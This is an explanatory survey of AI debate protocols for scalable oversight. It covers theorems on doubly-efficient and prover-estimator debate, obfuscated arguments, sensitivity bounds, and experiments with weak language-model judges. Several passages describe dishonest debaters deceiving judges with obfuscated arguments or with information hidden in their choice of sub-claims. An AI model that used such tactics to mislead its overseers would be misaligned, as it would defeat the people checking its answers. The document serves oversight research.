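If a hundred people were asked whether a study has a clear flaw, perhaps seventy-five would say yes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this disagreement by letting the oracle answer "yes" to each query with some fixed probability. The calculation's final answer is then also random, and the debate has to establish whether the probability of a final "yes" is above two thirds or below one third.

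Alice can no longer write out one correct transcript, because there are many possible ones. The debaters therefore build a transcript together, one bit at a time. In each round:

1. Alice states the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far.
2. Separate copies of Alice and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two and keeps the part after the decimal point.
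3. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the next bit is 1. Otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can accept this and continue, or stop the debate and claim that Alice's probability was wrong.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge samples the disputed step many times, asking people if necessary, and compares the result with the probability that Alice stated. Alice loses if the two are too far apart, and Bob loses if they are close. If Bob never stops the debate, the last bit is the verdict. The random numbers solve the problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. Their sum is random as long as one debater chooses its number at random, so a dishonest Alice can no longer pick coin tosses that favor her.

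Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and estimates a three-quarters probability that a person would find a clear flaw in it. Bob objects, so human raters look at that study without having to read the rest of the review. If about three quarters of them find a clear flaw, Alice wins.

Small errors can still add up. If Alice misstates each of 1,000 probabilities by a thousandth, no single error is worth disputing, but together they could reverse the verdict. The theorem therefore requires the calculation to be stable, meaning that if every probability in the oracle shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K* times that amount. A smaller *K* means a more stable calculation.

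The table gives the bounds that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved. *T* is the number of steps in the calculation, *S* the memory it uses and *l* the length of a query to the oracle. O(*T*) means "at most proportional to *T*", and O(1) means "no more than a fixed number".

| Human judgement | Protocol | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Judge's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Halving | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*S* log *T*) | O(1) |
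| Fixed | Full transcript with cross-examination | O(*T* log *T*) | O(*l* log *T*) | O(1) |
| Variable | Bit by bit with cross-examination | O(*K*² *T* log *T*) | O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) | O(*K*²) |

When human judgements are fixed, the right side always wins, and the judge has to ask a human at most one question. When they vary, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5. Taking the majority verdict over repeated debates improves these odds. With 101 independent runs, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

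The bound on queries for variable judgements doesn't depend on the length of the calculation, but it can still be enormous. With *K* equal to 1, the paper's constants require the judge to tell whether Alice's probability is within about 1/600 of the true one, which takes roughly 20 million samples. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also checked a version of this theorem, with different constants, in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Researchers usually write proofs like this to keep the argument simple, not to get the smallest possible number. Even so, the theorem is better evidence that human effort need not grow with the task than that the effort would be manageable. Even that advantage disappears for an unstable calculation, because *K* can be as large as *T*, and the judge saves no work once *K* reaches about the square root of *T*.

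The same protocols work when Alice has to come up with the solution herself. She might propose a plan for the caffeine review and justify it, and the debate would then be about whether the plan would pass a careful check. But the bounds on the honest debater's time cover only the checking. They don't cover finding a good plan, which may be much harder.

### Which argument the honest debater must be able to write

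All of these protocols establish what people would conclude if they checked every step. The debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and the judge's oracle must be reliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens if the oracle answers some queries wrongly. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, the 2026 paper on how debaters can mislead with true statements, models debate using the bit-by-bit protocol.

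The meaning of *T* also limits the theorem. *T* is the length of an argument that a person could check from beginning to end, given enough time, and the honest debater has to be able to produce the whole argument. This is reasonable for a long contract or a literature review, but much less reasonable for an AI that reasons with concepts people don't have. Such an AI might reach its answer in a few steps, each of which another AI could assess at once. If a person needed each step broken into ten simpler ones, each of those into ten more, and so on through nine levels, a single step for the AI would become a billion steps for the person. The honest debater would still be efficient by the theorem's definition, because its work would be roughly proportional to those billion steps.

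In their October 2024 summary, Shah and colleagues wrote that doubly-efficient debate was "not quite yet what we want" because the honest debater's work is polynomial in the length of the argument that a human could judge. They want it to be efficient relative to the shorter argument that an AI could judge. A debater that met this standard would have to defend the shorter argument without writing out the longer one. This would expose it to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments split into so many steps that neither debater can find the faulty one. Shah and colleagues had work in progress that they hoped would close this gap, and if it succeeded, they expected it to influence which protocols they tested in experiments.

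## Can an honest debater answer an argument that neither side can check?

Under ordinary debate rules, an honest debater usually cannot answer an argument that neither side can check. The debater may know that such an argument, called an obfuscated argument, contains an error but be unable to say where. Since 2025, theorists have found rules under which a liar gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument, but these rules also fail to reward some true claims.

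### How the problem came up

The problem emerged from experiments in which both the debaters and the judges were people. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates about physics puzzles, such as one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they couldn't work out the answers themselves. This was not DeepMind research. Barnes was at OpenAI when Filan (2021) interviewed her a few months later, though she had earlier been research assistant to DeepMind's chief scientist.

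At first, dishonest debaters did well by being evasive or by changing what their words meant. Barnes and Christiano tightened the rules in response. Each debater had to list the claims that supported an answer, the opponent could object to them, and the debate continued on one disputed claim at a time. Cross-examination dealt with shifting meanings. But even after all the changes, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

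The liar doesn't need to know where the error is either. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement *F*. She picks a statement *A* that has an even chance of being true, and claims both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first claim is false if *A* is false, and the second is false if *A* is true, because *F* is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and nobody can tell which without finding out whether *A* is true. She then defends each claim in the same way, using new uncertain statements. This gives four claims, one of them false, then eight, and 1,024 after ten rounds. In the physics debates, the uncertain statements were intermediate results that an honest debater might plausibly have used.

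### One false claim in a thousand

Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 sub-claims, her conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is false. Bob knows the conclusion is wrong, but neither debater knows which sub-claim is false.

Bob can be in this position because a quick test may show that a conclusion is false without revealing the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. A fast test can show that a huge number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two large primes, and Alice claims that it is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 up to its square root into 1,000 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can run the test, so they know that one range must contain a factor. Bob can't say which one without making real progress towards factoring the number, and nobody knows an efficient way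 to do that.

If Bob has to choose one sub-claim to dispute, he can only guess, and he finds the false one on average once in 1,000 debates. In the other 999, the judge checks a true statement and Alice wins. Bob would need about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of exposing her even once. A model trained this way would be rewarded for the lie 999 times for every penalty.

The judge learns very little from each debate. A judge who started at even odds, checked one of the 1,000 sub-claims and found it true would be 50.025% confident that the whole argument was sound.

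Judges can't simply distrust long arguments in which every step has to hold, because honest arguments can look the same. One honest physics argument had already reached about 30 claims with less than half of it written out. To favour the honest side on a single claim, judges often had to be at least 99% sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. In the cryptography example, Bob might at least persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, so Alice's failure to find a factor means little. In physics, his suspicion might come from having solved many similar problems and sensing that Alice's approach is messy. That sense is hard to turn into steps that a layperson can check.

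The obstacle here is Bob's ignorance, not the amount the judge has to read. By the logarithmic bound in *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge needs to read only about 20 bits for an input of a million bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote that paper at Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute (a government research body), the University of Haifa and Rutgers University. Their main theorem also gives the converse, that debate can efficiently decide every question a judge can settle by reading so little. They also proved that a judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, and checking at random saves at most about three.

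It is an open question whether these results hold for debaters with limited computing power. Bob needs only ten bits to point to one of 1,000 sub-claims, but in this example he doesn't know which one to choose. He would know if he had unlimited computing power.

### Letting Bob say how unsure he is

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by having the honest debater write out the complete argument, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that this argument may be far too long for any AI to produce. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Brown-Cohen (Google DeepMind), Irving (UK AI Security Institute) and Piliouras (Google DeepMind), proposes a protocol in which Bob, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. He no longer has to find the error. Alice, the *prover*, has to show that one of his probabilities is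 wrong, and in which direction.

A debate runs as follows:

1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for each sub-claim. He can make it depend on whether the earlier ones are true.
4. The protocol uses Bob's probabilities to draw "true" or "false" at random for each sub-claim, then works out whether the claim would hold if those draws were correct.
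5. Alice picks one sub-claim. It becomes the claim for the next round, and Bob is held to the probability he gave it.
6. When the claims are simple enough for a person, the judge decides whether the last one is true.

Let *p* be Bob's probability for the current claim. Let *m* be 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false, according to Bob's own draws in the earlier rounds and to the judge in the last. Let *s* be 1 if Alice said that *p* was too low, −1 if she said it was too high, and 0 if she said it was about right. Alice's pay for the round is

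*w* · *s* · (*m* − *p*)

and Bob loses whatever she gains. The weight *w* grows by a fixed factor each round and reaches 1 in the last. Alice also gets a small opening payment if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer.

Bob must give a probability for any claim Alice names. She scores by noticing that his probabilities for the parts of a claim don't fit his probability for the whole or, in the last round, the judge's verdict. She can't score merely by naming claims whose probabilities are hard to estimate.

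### The thousand claims again

Alice now defends her false conclusion and its 1,000 sub-claims under this protocol. To keep the example short, suppose she splits the conclusion only once and the judge can check any sub-claim directly.

Bob knows the conclusion is false, so he gives it a probability of 0, and Alice gets no opening payment. He doesn't know which sub-claim is false, so he gives each one a 99.9% chance of being true and correlates them so that exactly one is false in every draw. The conclusion is then false in every draw, which matches his probability of 0, so Alice earns nothing for inconsistency.

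She then has to pick a sub-claim and bet against the 99.9%. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. If she says it is too high, the signs are reversed. Her average score is zero either way, whereas under the old rules she won 999 times out of 1,000 with this argument.

But if Alice knew that, say, sub-claim 417 was the false one, she could pick it, object that 99.9% was too high and receive 0.999. The proof rules this out by letting Bob use Alice's own abilities in his calculation, including any she could use to find the error. This assumption is reasonable if both debaters are copies of one model, but much less so if Alice is the stronger model or can hide what she knows.

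Suppose that Alice's conclusion and all 1,000 sub-claims are true. An honest Bob would give everything a probability of 1, and Alice would collect the opening payment. But a dishonest Bob can behave as he did before, insisting that the conclusion is false and giving each sub-claim a probability of 99.9%. The table shows Alice's average pay for two choices of the factor by which the weight grows.

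| Alice's conclusion | Bob's probability for it | Pay if the weight grows by 4 | Pay if the weight grows by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True | 1 | 0.0625 | 0.000001 |
| True | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

With a factor of 4, Bob does better by lying, and Alice gets only 0.001 for telling the truth. Bob does better by being honest when the factor is 1,000, but the opening reward is then so small that Alice gets only a millionth more for telling the truth than for lying. That difference makes honesty the better strategy in principle, but noise would hide it in any real training run.

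### What the proof guarantees

A tiny doubt about each part of the true argument can overturn the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude such arguments by requiring *stability*, as doubly-efficient debate does when human judgements vary, but here the condition applies to each step separately. A step is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of its sub-claims shift the probability of the claim they support by at most ρε. This has to hold however the errors are related. When ρ is small, Bob can't hide a large lie about a claim in small lies about its sub-claims.

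The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error. A July 2026 revision adopts a fix by Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun. The corrected result has two parts, and in both, *d* is the number of times the debaters split a claim.

*Completeness* guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) if she can correctly answer every sub-claim in her argument and every step is ρ-stable. This holds however much computing power Bob has. If each of these two conditions fails on at most a fraction γ of questions, the guarantee holds on all but at most a fraction 2γ of them.

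*Soundness* limits the reward a dishonest Alice can get. Whatever strategy she uses, some Bob can hold her average reward to at most *c*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η, where *c* is the fraction of questions she answers correctly and η is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more. Soundness holds even if her arguments are unstable and nobody can solve the sub-claims.

If Alice lies on a tenth of questions, she can therefore earn at most 90% of what always being honest would guarantee her, plus η. If the conditions for completeness hold on 99% of questions and training gets close enough to the best strategies, she will answer fewer than 5% of questions wrongly.

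Completeness holds because the weights grow each round. Suppose that ρ is 4 and Bob understates the probability of a true claim by 0.8. To stay consistent, he has to be wrong by at least 0.2 about some sub-claim, and Alice, who knows the answers, picks the one where he is most wrong. After another split his error may shrink to 0.05, but the penalty per unit of error is four times what it was a round earlier, so the total penalty for the lie never shrinks. When Bob eventually contradicts himself or the judge contradicts him, he loses more than he saved on the opening payment.

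The proof of soundness constructs a Bob whose errors Alice can't exploit. It starts with a Bob who considers every combination of true and false sub-claims equally likely. If Alice could compute a test that distinguishes his probabilities from the true answers on average over many questions, the procedure adjusts his probabilities in the direction the test indicates, then looks for another test. The number of adjustments is limited, so the finished Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. On average, she gains almost nothing from any bet she can think of against his probabilities.

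But nobody can run this procedure, because every adjustment requires the true answers to sub-claims that may be impossibly hard. The proof shows that a good Bob exists, and developers would have to hope that training finds him. It also lets Bob adapt after Alice has settled on her strategy, which game theorists call a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. In practice, developers would have to update Bob several times for each update to Alice. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims in each split. Ten sub-claims have 1,024 combinations of true and false, and 1,000 have more than 10^300. An argument with 1,000 parts would therefore have to be split ten ways, three times over. In the example, Bob's probabilities for true sub-claims would then go from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, and Alice would still gain nothing.

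### Which arguments are stable?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how much stability can vary between arguments for the same claim. Suppose both sides agree to accept a claim if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of those 66, so a paper picked at random from her list has at least a one-in-four chance of revealing a mistake. This argument is 4-stable. If she lists only 50 papers, a single mistake is enough to overturn the majority. Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so ρ is 50.

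The argument with 1,000 necessary sub-claims is worse still, with a ρ of 1,000. Many sound arguments have this form, including mathematical proofs, in which one false step can invalidate the result. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, Alice may know the answer to every sub-claim and still earn hardly more than a liar. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that their protocol can't accurately judge some questions even when both debaters know the answer. They suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical sub-claims and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. This would work if important questions divided neatly into exact reasoning and accumulated evidence, which they call an optimistic hope.

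Another way to make an argument stable is to support each sub-claim with many independent pieces of evidence and take a vote, so that a few mistakes do little damage. But the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If ten studies rely on the same faulty dataset, they will all be wrong, and the vote will make a false claim look robust. A false assumption of independence could therefore lead the judge to accept a lie, whereas a failure of stability in the basic theorem means only that some true claims go unrewarded.

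Barnes and Christiano found that the judge couldn't distinguish a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. When arguments are unstable, prover-estimator debate doesn't distinguish them either, and it gives almost no reward for both. This improves safety, because a system trained this way would have no reason to obfuscate. But it could leave developers without a usable training signal on questions that only a long chain of reasoning can settle, which may include many of the questions where they most need help.

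### A simpler protocol, and a limit on all of them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* was written by Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, Lijie Chen of the University of California, Berkeley, and Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind. They noticed that stability is the same as *fractional block sensitivity*, which complexity theorists already used to study how many questions a checker must ask.

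The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that can be given to sets of sub-claims, where a set counts only if the verdict would change if Alice were wrong about every sub-claim in the set. Each weight must be zero or more, and the weights of the sets that contain any one sub-claim can add up to at most 1. When Alice needs all 1,000 sub-claims, each one forms such a set by itself, so the total is 1,000. When she has 66 papers and can lose 16 without changing the verdict, every set must contain at least 17 papers, so the total can't exceed 66/17, or about 3.9.

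The same calculation tells Bob how often to check each sub-claim, which leads to a simpler protocol:

1. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is. If the result exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using the probabilities from his calculation, and the debate continues on that one.
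4. After *d* splits, the judge checks the claim that is left.

Li and colleagues prove that if Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever she does. With the 66-of-99 argument at each of three levels, that probability is at least 1 in 64, even though the full argument has 970,299 parts at the bottom level. About 200 repetitions would expose her roughly 96% of the time. An honest Alice wins every repetition, provided she can solve all the sub-claims and keep her argument below the limit.

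This improves on prover-estimator debate in three ways. Bob only needs to understand how the argument fits together, not judge whether any sub-claim is true, so the protocol doesn't depend on a Bob that nobody knows how to build. The guarantee applies to each question instead of to an average over many. Honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, which should be easier to reach in training than an equilibrium in which Bob has to adapt to Alice.

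It does not help with unstable arguments. If the limit is 4, Alice loses immediately because her argument needs 1,000 sub-claims, even if they are all true. If developers raise the limit to 1,000, she can make the argument, but Bob is again picking sub-claims at random and will catch a lie once in 1,000 debates.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and each final question is different, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* times to be right with probability 1 − ε. For the argument with 1,000 necessary sub-claims, 90% reliability requires at least 800 consultations. This total includes Bob's own predictions of what people would say as well as questions put to actual people. The limit applies to each argument separately, which is why they call their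 protocol *instance-optimal*. Doubly-efficient debate can use just one question to a person, but only because the debaters have already worked through the entire argument.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano suspected that debate could be trusted only with arguments small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. The lower bound proves a version of this, but only if human judgement is a black box. The classic single-prover results open the box, but Li and colleagues consider that implausible here, since someone would more or less have to read the code that produces human judgement. They mention another 2026 paper, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, that uses a single prover and no opponent, but it requires either a calculation that can tolerate some wrong answers or judgements with a special algebraic structure.

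A more promising possibility is that Bob may know more than he does in these models. A debater that can solve the same problems as Alice might have a quick way to tell which branch of her argument is suspect, and Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could exploit this. How often real debaters have such shortcuts is an empirical question. The proofs also assume that the judge's final answer is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the unsolved problems, along with the possibility that debaters could hide information in the sub-claims they choose.

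## How well do weak models judge strong ones?

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) describes a large experiment at Google DeepMind. Language models judged answers more accurately after a debate between two stronger models than after hearing from only one. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, though, debate was clearly better only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. The models used were current in mid-2024 and are now long out of date.

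Brown-Cohen, who works on the debate theorems, was one of the paper's eleven authors, along with Shah and Albanie. The theorems describe debaters that play well and a judge whose final answer is correct, but the experiment assumed neither. The researchers prompted ordinary models to debate, without training them for it, and counted how often the judge chose the right answer.

### Nine tasks and four judges

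Every question had two possible answers, so a judge that guessed would score 50%. Kenton and colleagues used 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to language models.

Three of the tasks were *extractive*, meaning the answer lay in a text that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't (a design called information asymmetry). The texts were long stories in the QuALITY task, Wikipedia articles in BoolQ, and experts' explanations of very hard science questions in GPQA-extractive. Debaters could quote from the text, and a program showed the judge whether each quotation was exact.

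One BoolQ debate was about whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. One argued that this makes the cystic duct part of the common bile duct, and so the same thing. The other argued that two ducts that join must be separate. Even when a quotation is genuine, the judge has to work out which conclusion follows from it.

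In the five *closed* tasks, the judge sees everything the debaters see, so the judge and debaters differ only in ability. These tasks cover school and college subjects (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school mathematics with solutions written as code (GSM8KQA), logical deduction (PrOntoQA), and the hard science questions again, this time without the explanations (GPQA). The ninth task, MMMU, combines college-level questions with images, which the judge can also see.

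Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing in the main experiments. The judges were GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so it was the only judge for MMMU.

### Six ways to reach a verdict

Kenton and colleagues compared six protocols.

| Protocol | Who argues | Who picks the answer to argue for |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question answering without the article | Nobody | – |
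| Direct question answering with the article (extractive tasks only) | Nobody, but the judge reads the text | – |
| Consultancy | One consultant, whom the judge questions | The experimenters, who pick the wrong answer half the time |
| Open consultancy | One consultant, whom the judge questions | The consultant |
| Debate | Two debaters with opposite answers | The experimenters |
| Open debate | Two debaters with opposite answers | One debater, called the protagonist |

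Consultancy resembles everyday chatbot use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

In one consultancy, the consultant had to argue that a computer program first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge asked for the program's name, the player's name and a source. The consultant retreated to a vaguer claim about a program called Handtalk sometime in the 1990s. The judge noticed this and correctly chose 2016.

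Debates ran for three rounds, with a 150-word limit per turn. Both debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could reply to the other until the next round. For each turn, a debater produced four drafts and used the one that Gemini 1.5 Pro selected as most persuasive. Debaters and consultants were prompted to persuade the judge, and consultants were also told that winning mattered more than absolute honesty.

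### Results with and without a hidden text

Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy on every task. Whether they were more accurate after debate than with no help depended on the task and the judge.

| Judge | Extractive tasks: debate compared with the judge alone, without the article | Closed tasks: debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
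| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the extractive tasks, every judge did best when it could read the article. When it couldn't, a debate between two stronger models about the article gave the weak judge some of the missing information, but helped it less than the article did.

On the closed tasks, Kenton and colleagues give the most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from any debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability to study. Debate helped the two mid-strength judges slightly or not at all.

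The p-value of 0.037 for GPT-3.5 means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4% of the time if debate had no effect. This is weak evidence, because the researchers compared several protocols across four judges and three kinds of task, and about one comparison in twenty passes the usual 5% threshold by luck when there is no real difference. The result for Gemini 1.0 Pro doesn't show that debate was useless, since both results are compatible with a small gain. On the image questions, debate and direct answering didn't differ significantly (p = 0.11). With only 128 questions, the sampling error on a single accuracy score is about 4 percentage points, so this test could easily have missed a modest effect.

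Debate's consistent win over consultancy is only limited evidence for debate, because consultancy is easy to beat. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always accepted its answer would score 50%, even on questions the judge could have answered correctly alone. Kenton and colleagues chose this rule to imitate the worst case of training on human ratings, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. They acknowledge that it makes consultancy a weak baseline. They say strong evidence for debate would be a significant advantage over direct question answering across the tasks, but they didn't find one.

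### When the stronger model chooses its own answer

In real training, a model would choose which answer to argue for and would sometimes choose wrongly, rather than being assigned the wrong answer half the time. The open protocols test whether the judge detects these mistakes.

Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer to 88% of the extractive questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images. Kenton and colleagues found that in open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept the model's wrong choices as its right ones. In open debate, where a second copy of the model argued for the other answer, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices but somewhat worse at accepting right ones.

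This matters for training. Suppose a judge agrees with everything the consultant says, and the consultant answers 84 of 100 closed questions correctly. The judge is then right 84 times too, but the consultant earns as much reward for each wrong answer as for each right one, so training does not push it to change any of its answers. The table compares this judge with a hypothetical debate judge that accepts 80% of right choices and 40% of wrong ones.

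| Out of 100 closed questions | Judge that always agrees | Invented debate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices that earn reward | 84 of 84 | 67 of 84 |
| Wrong choices that earn reward | 16 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Correct verdicts | 84 | 77 |

The debate judge is less accurate overall, but a model trained with it would earn reward twice as often for a right answer as for a wrong one. So accuracy alone is a poor measure of a training signal when the model being judged is usually right.

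On the extractive tasks, judges were more accurate overall in open consultancy than in open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both, while weaker judges did worse in debate. Simply trusting the stronger model fails on the questions it gets wrong, which are the ones oversight is for, though it could work well for a developer who only wants the best answer today.

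Kenton and colleagues reused the earlier debates for this comparison. They treated the debater assigned the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro would have picked when asked directly as the protagonist. The second debater therefore always had to disagree, even when it would have chosen the same answer. They suggest letting both debaters choose freely, which might recover some of the right answers that judges rejected.

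### Do better debaters help the judge?

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, and whether it stays easier as debaters improve. They used *Elo ratings*, which chess federations use to rank players by their results against each other. They had five debaters compete in one-round debates: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with one draft per turn and with four. If debater *i* has rating *E*ᵢ and debater *j* has rating *E*ⱼ, the expected share of debates that *i* wins is

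1 / (1 + 10^((*E*ⱼ − *E*ᵢ)/500))

A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 61% of the time. The researchers also gave each debater two ratings, one for debates where it argued for the right answer and one for debates where it argued for the wrong answer.

All five debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. This supports the claim by Irving and colleagues that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least for these models and questions. On the extractive tasks, the advantage was slightly larger for more persuasive debaters, but on the closed tasks there was no clear trend. The advantage may also be inflated, because developers had trained all of these models to be honest, which could make them bad at defending a falsehood.

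More persuasive debaters also led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was small and came mostly from the extractive tasks. On the closed tasks, neither the ratings nor the judge's accuracy varied much between debaters. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on the debaters when they have no other source of information. The main judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was at least as capable as every debater, so stronger debaters narrowed the gap in ability. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave broadly similar results as a judge, but a real test of the method would need debaters far more capable than the judge.

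### More rounds, more drafts, more thinking

The researchers then changed one feature of the set-up at a time. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. In theory, extra rounds let a judge settle problems far beyond its own ability, so Kenton and colleagues say this result is mildly discouraging. Two-choice questions may leave little to discuss after the opening arguments, and debaters trained to debate might use the later rounds better.

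Drafting four arguments and keeping the most persuasive one seemed to raise a debater's Elo rating but not the judge's accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also count this as a mildly negative sign, because choosing the most persuasive draft is a low-compute approximation of training a debater to win. The experiment couldn't show what training on a judge's verdicts does to a debater.

*Chain of thought*, in which the judge reasons step by step before deciding, made no difference or made the judge worse. It usually helps a model solving a problem alone. Kenton and colleagues guess that weak judges who did their own reasoning ignored the debaters' better reasoning. Showing the judge six worked examples didn't help, nor did having the debaters speak in turn instead of simultaneously.

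Judges often favoured an answer because of its position in the list, whether first or second, and did so more in debate than in the other protocols. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one side on average, but it doesn't make any single verdict more reliable.

### Poor judges, or nothing to add?

Kenton and colleagues suspect that debate did badly on closed tasks partly because models are bad at judging debates. Developers tune models more to answer questions directly than to weigh two opposing arguments, because users ask for direct answers and most benchmarks measure them.

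The researchers examined 24 closed-task debates to find out why Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, had reached the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 debates about logical deduction, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The 12 debates about common misconceptions failed for more varied reasons, and better judging would not have fixed all of them. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found a reading that supported its answer. In two others, the honest debater had argued badly.

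A less favourable explanation is that debate mainly gives the judge information it lacks, and adds little once the judge can see everything. Results on the QuALITY reading task give this some support. In early experiments with human debaters and human judges, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve accuracy. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate between skilled people did help, but stopped helping when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Many of the judges' errors in their consultancies arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. In a debate, an opponent who has read the same story can quote that evidence.

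Khan and colleagues (2024) got much stronger results from language models by selecting their most persuasive arguments. With debate, human judges reached 88% accuracy and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. Kenton and colleagues followed this study most closely, and their extractive results extend it to new texts and models. But they also point out that Khan's judges did better when they saw only the verified quotations than when they saw the arguments as well, and that extra rounds didn't help. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the quotation checker, which a person overseeing a superhuman AI is unlikely to have. Khan and colleagues also found no gain in a few tests without a hidden text, although the judge in those was the same model as the debaters.

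If poor judging is the main problem, training the judges should help. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* tested this with a judge and two debaters that all came from the same base model. One version of the judge was trained on 500 examples with debates, and another on the same 500 without them. Debate raised accuracy from 69.2% to 69.75% for GPT-3.5, from 73.0% to 77.65% for GPT-4o mini, and from 79.8% to 82.85% for GPT-4o, though the GPT-4o gain was not statistically significant. Training may therefore remove the harm seen when Gemini 1.5 Pro judged itself, but the gains were modest, and close to zero for GPT-3.5, the weakest model.

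### Stronger models with nothing hidden

The claim that debate can't help without hidden information looks too strong, given a test on newer models by three researchers outside DeepMind. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge whether a stronger model's solution was correct. The judges could see the whole problem and solution. The problems were 976 programming challenges and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid.

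In this version of debate, the stronger model writes a solution and defends it, while a second copy of the model critiques the solution and indicates whether it agrees. The baseline is open consultancy, which has the same defence but no critic. Neither setup requires a model to argue for an answer it would not have chosen, which removes the handicap that made consultancy so easy to beat in the earlier work.

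Elasky and colleagues scored judges by *macro-F1*, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge can't get a high score by approving everything. The table shows how debate changed the score in percentage points, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves instead of summarising what the debaters said.

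| Stronger model and judge | Problems each solves alone | Change from debate | Judge checks the solution: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
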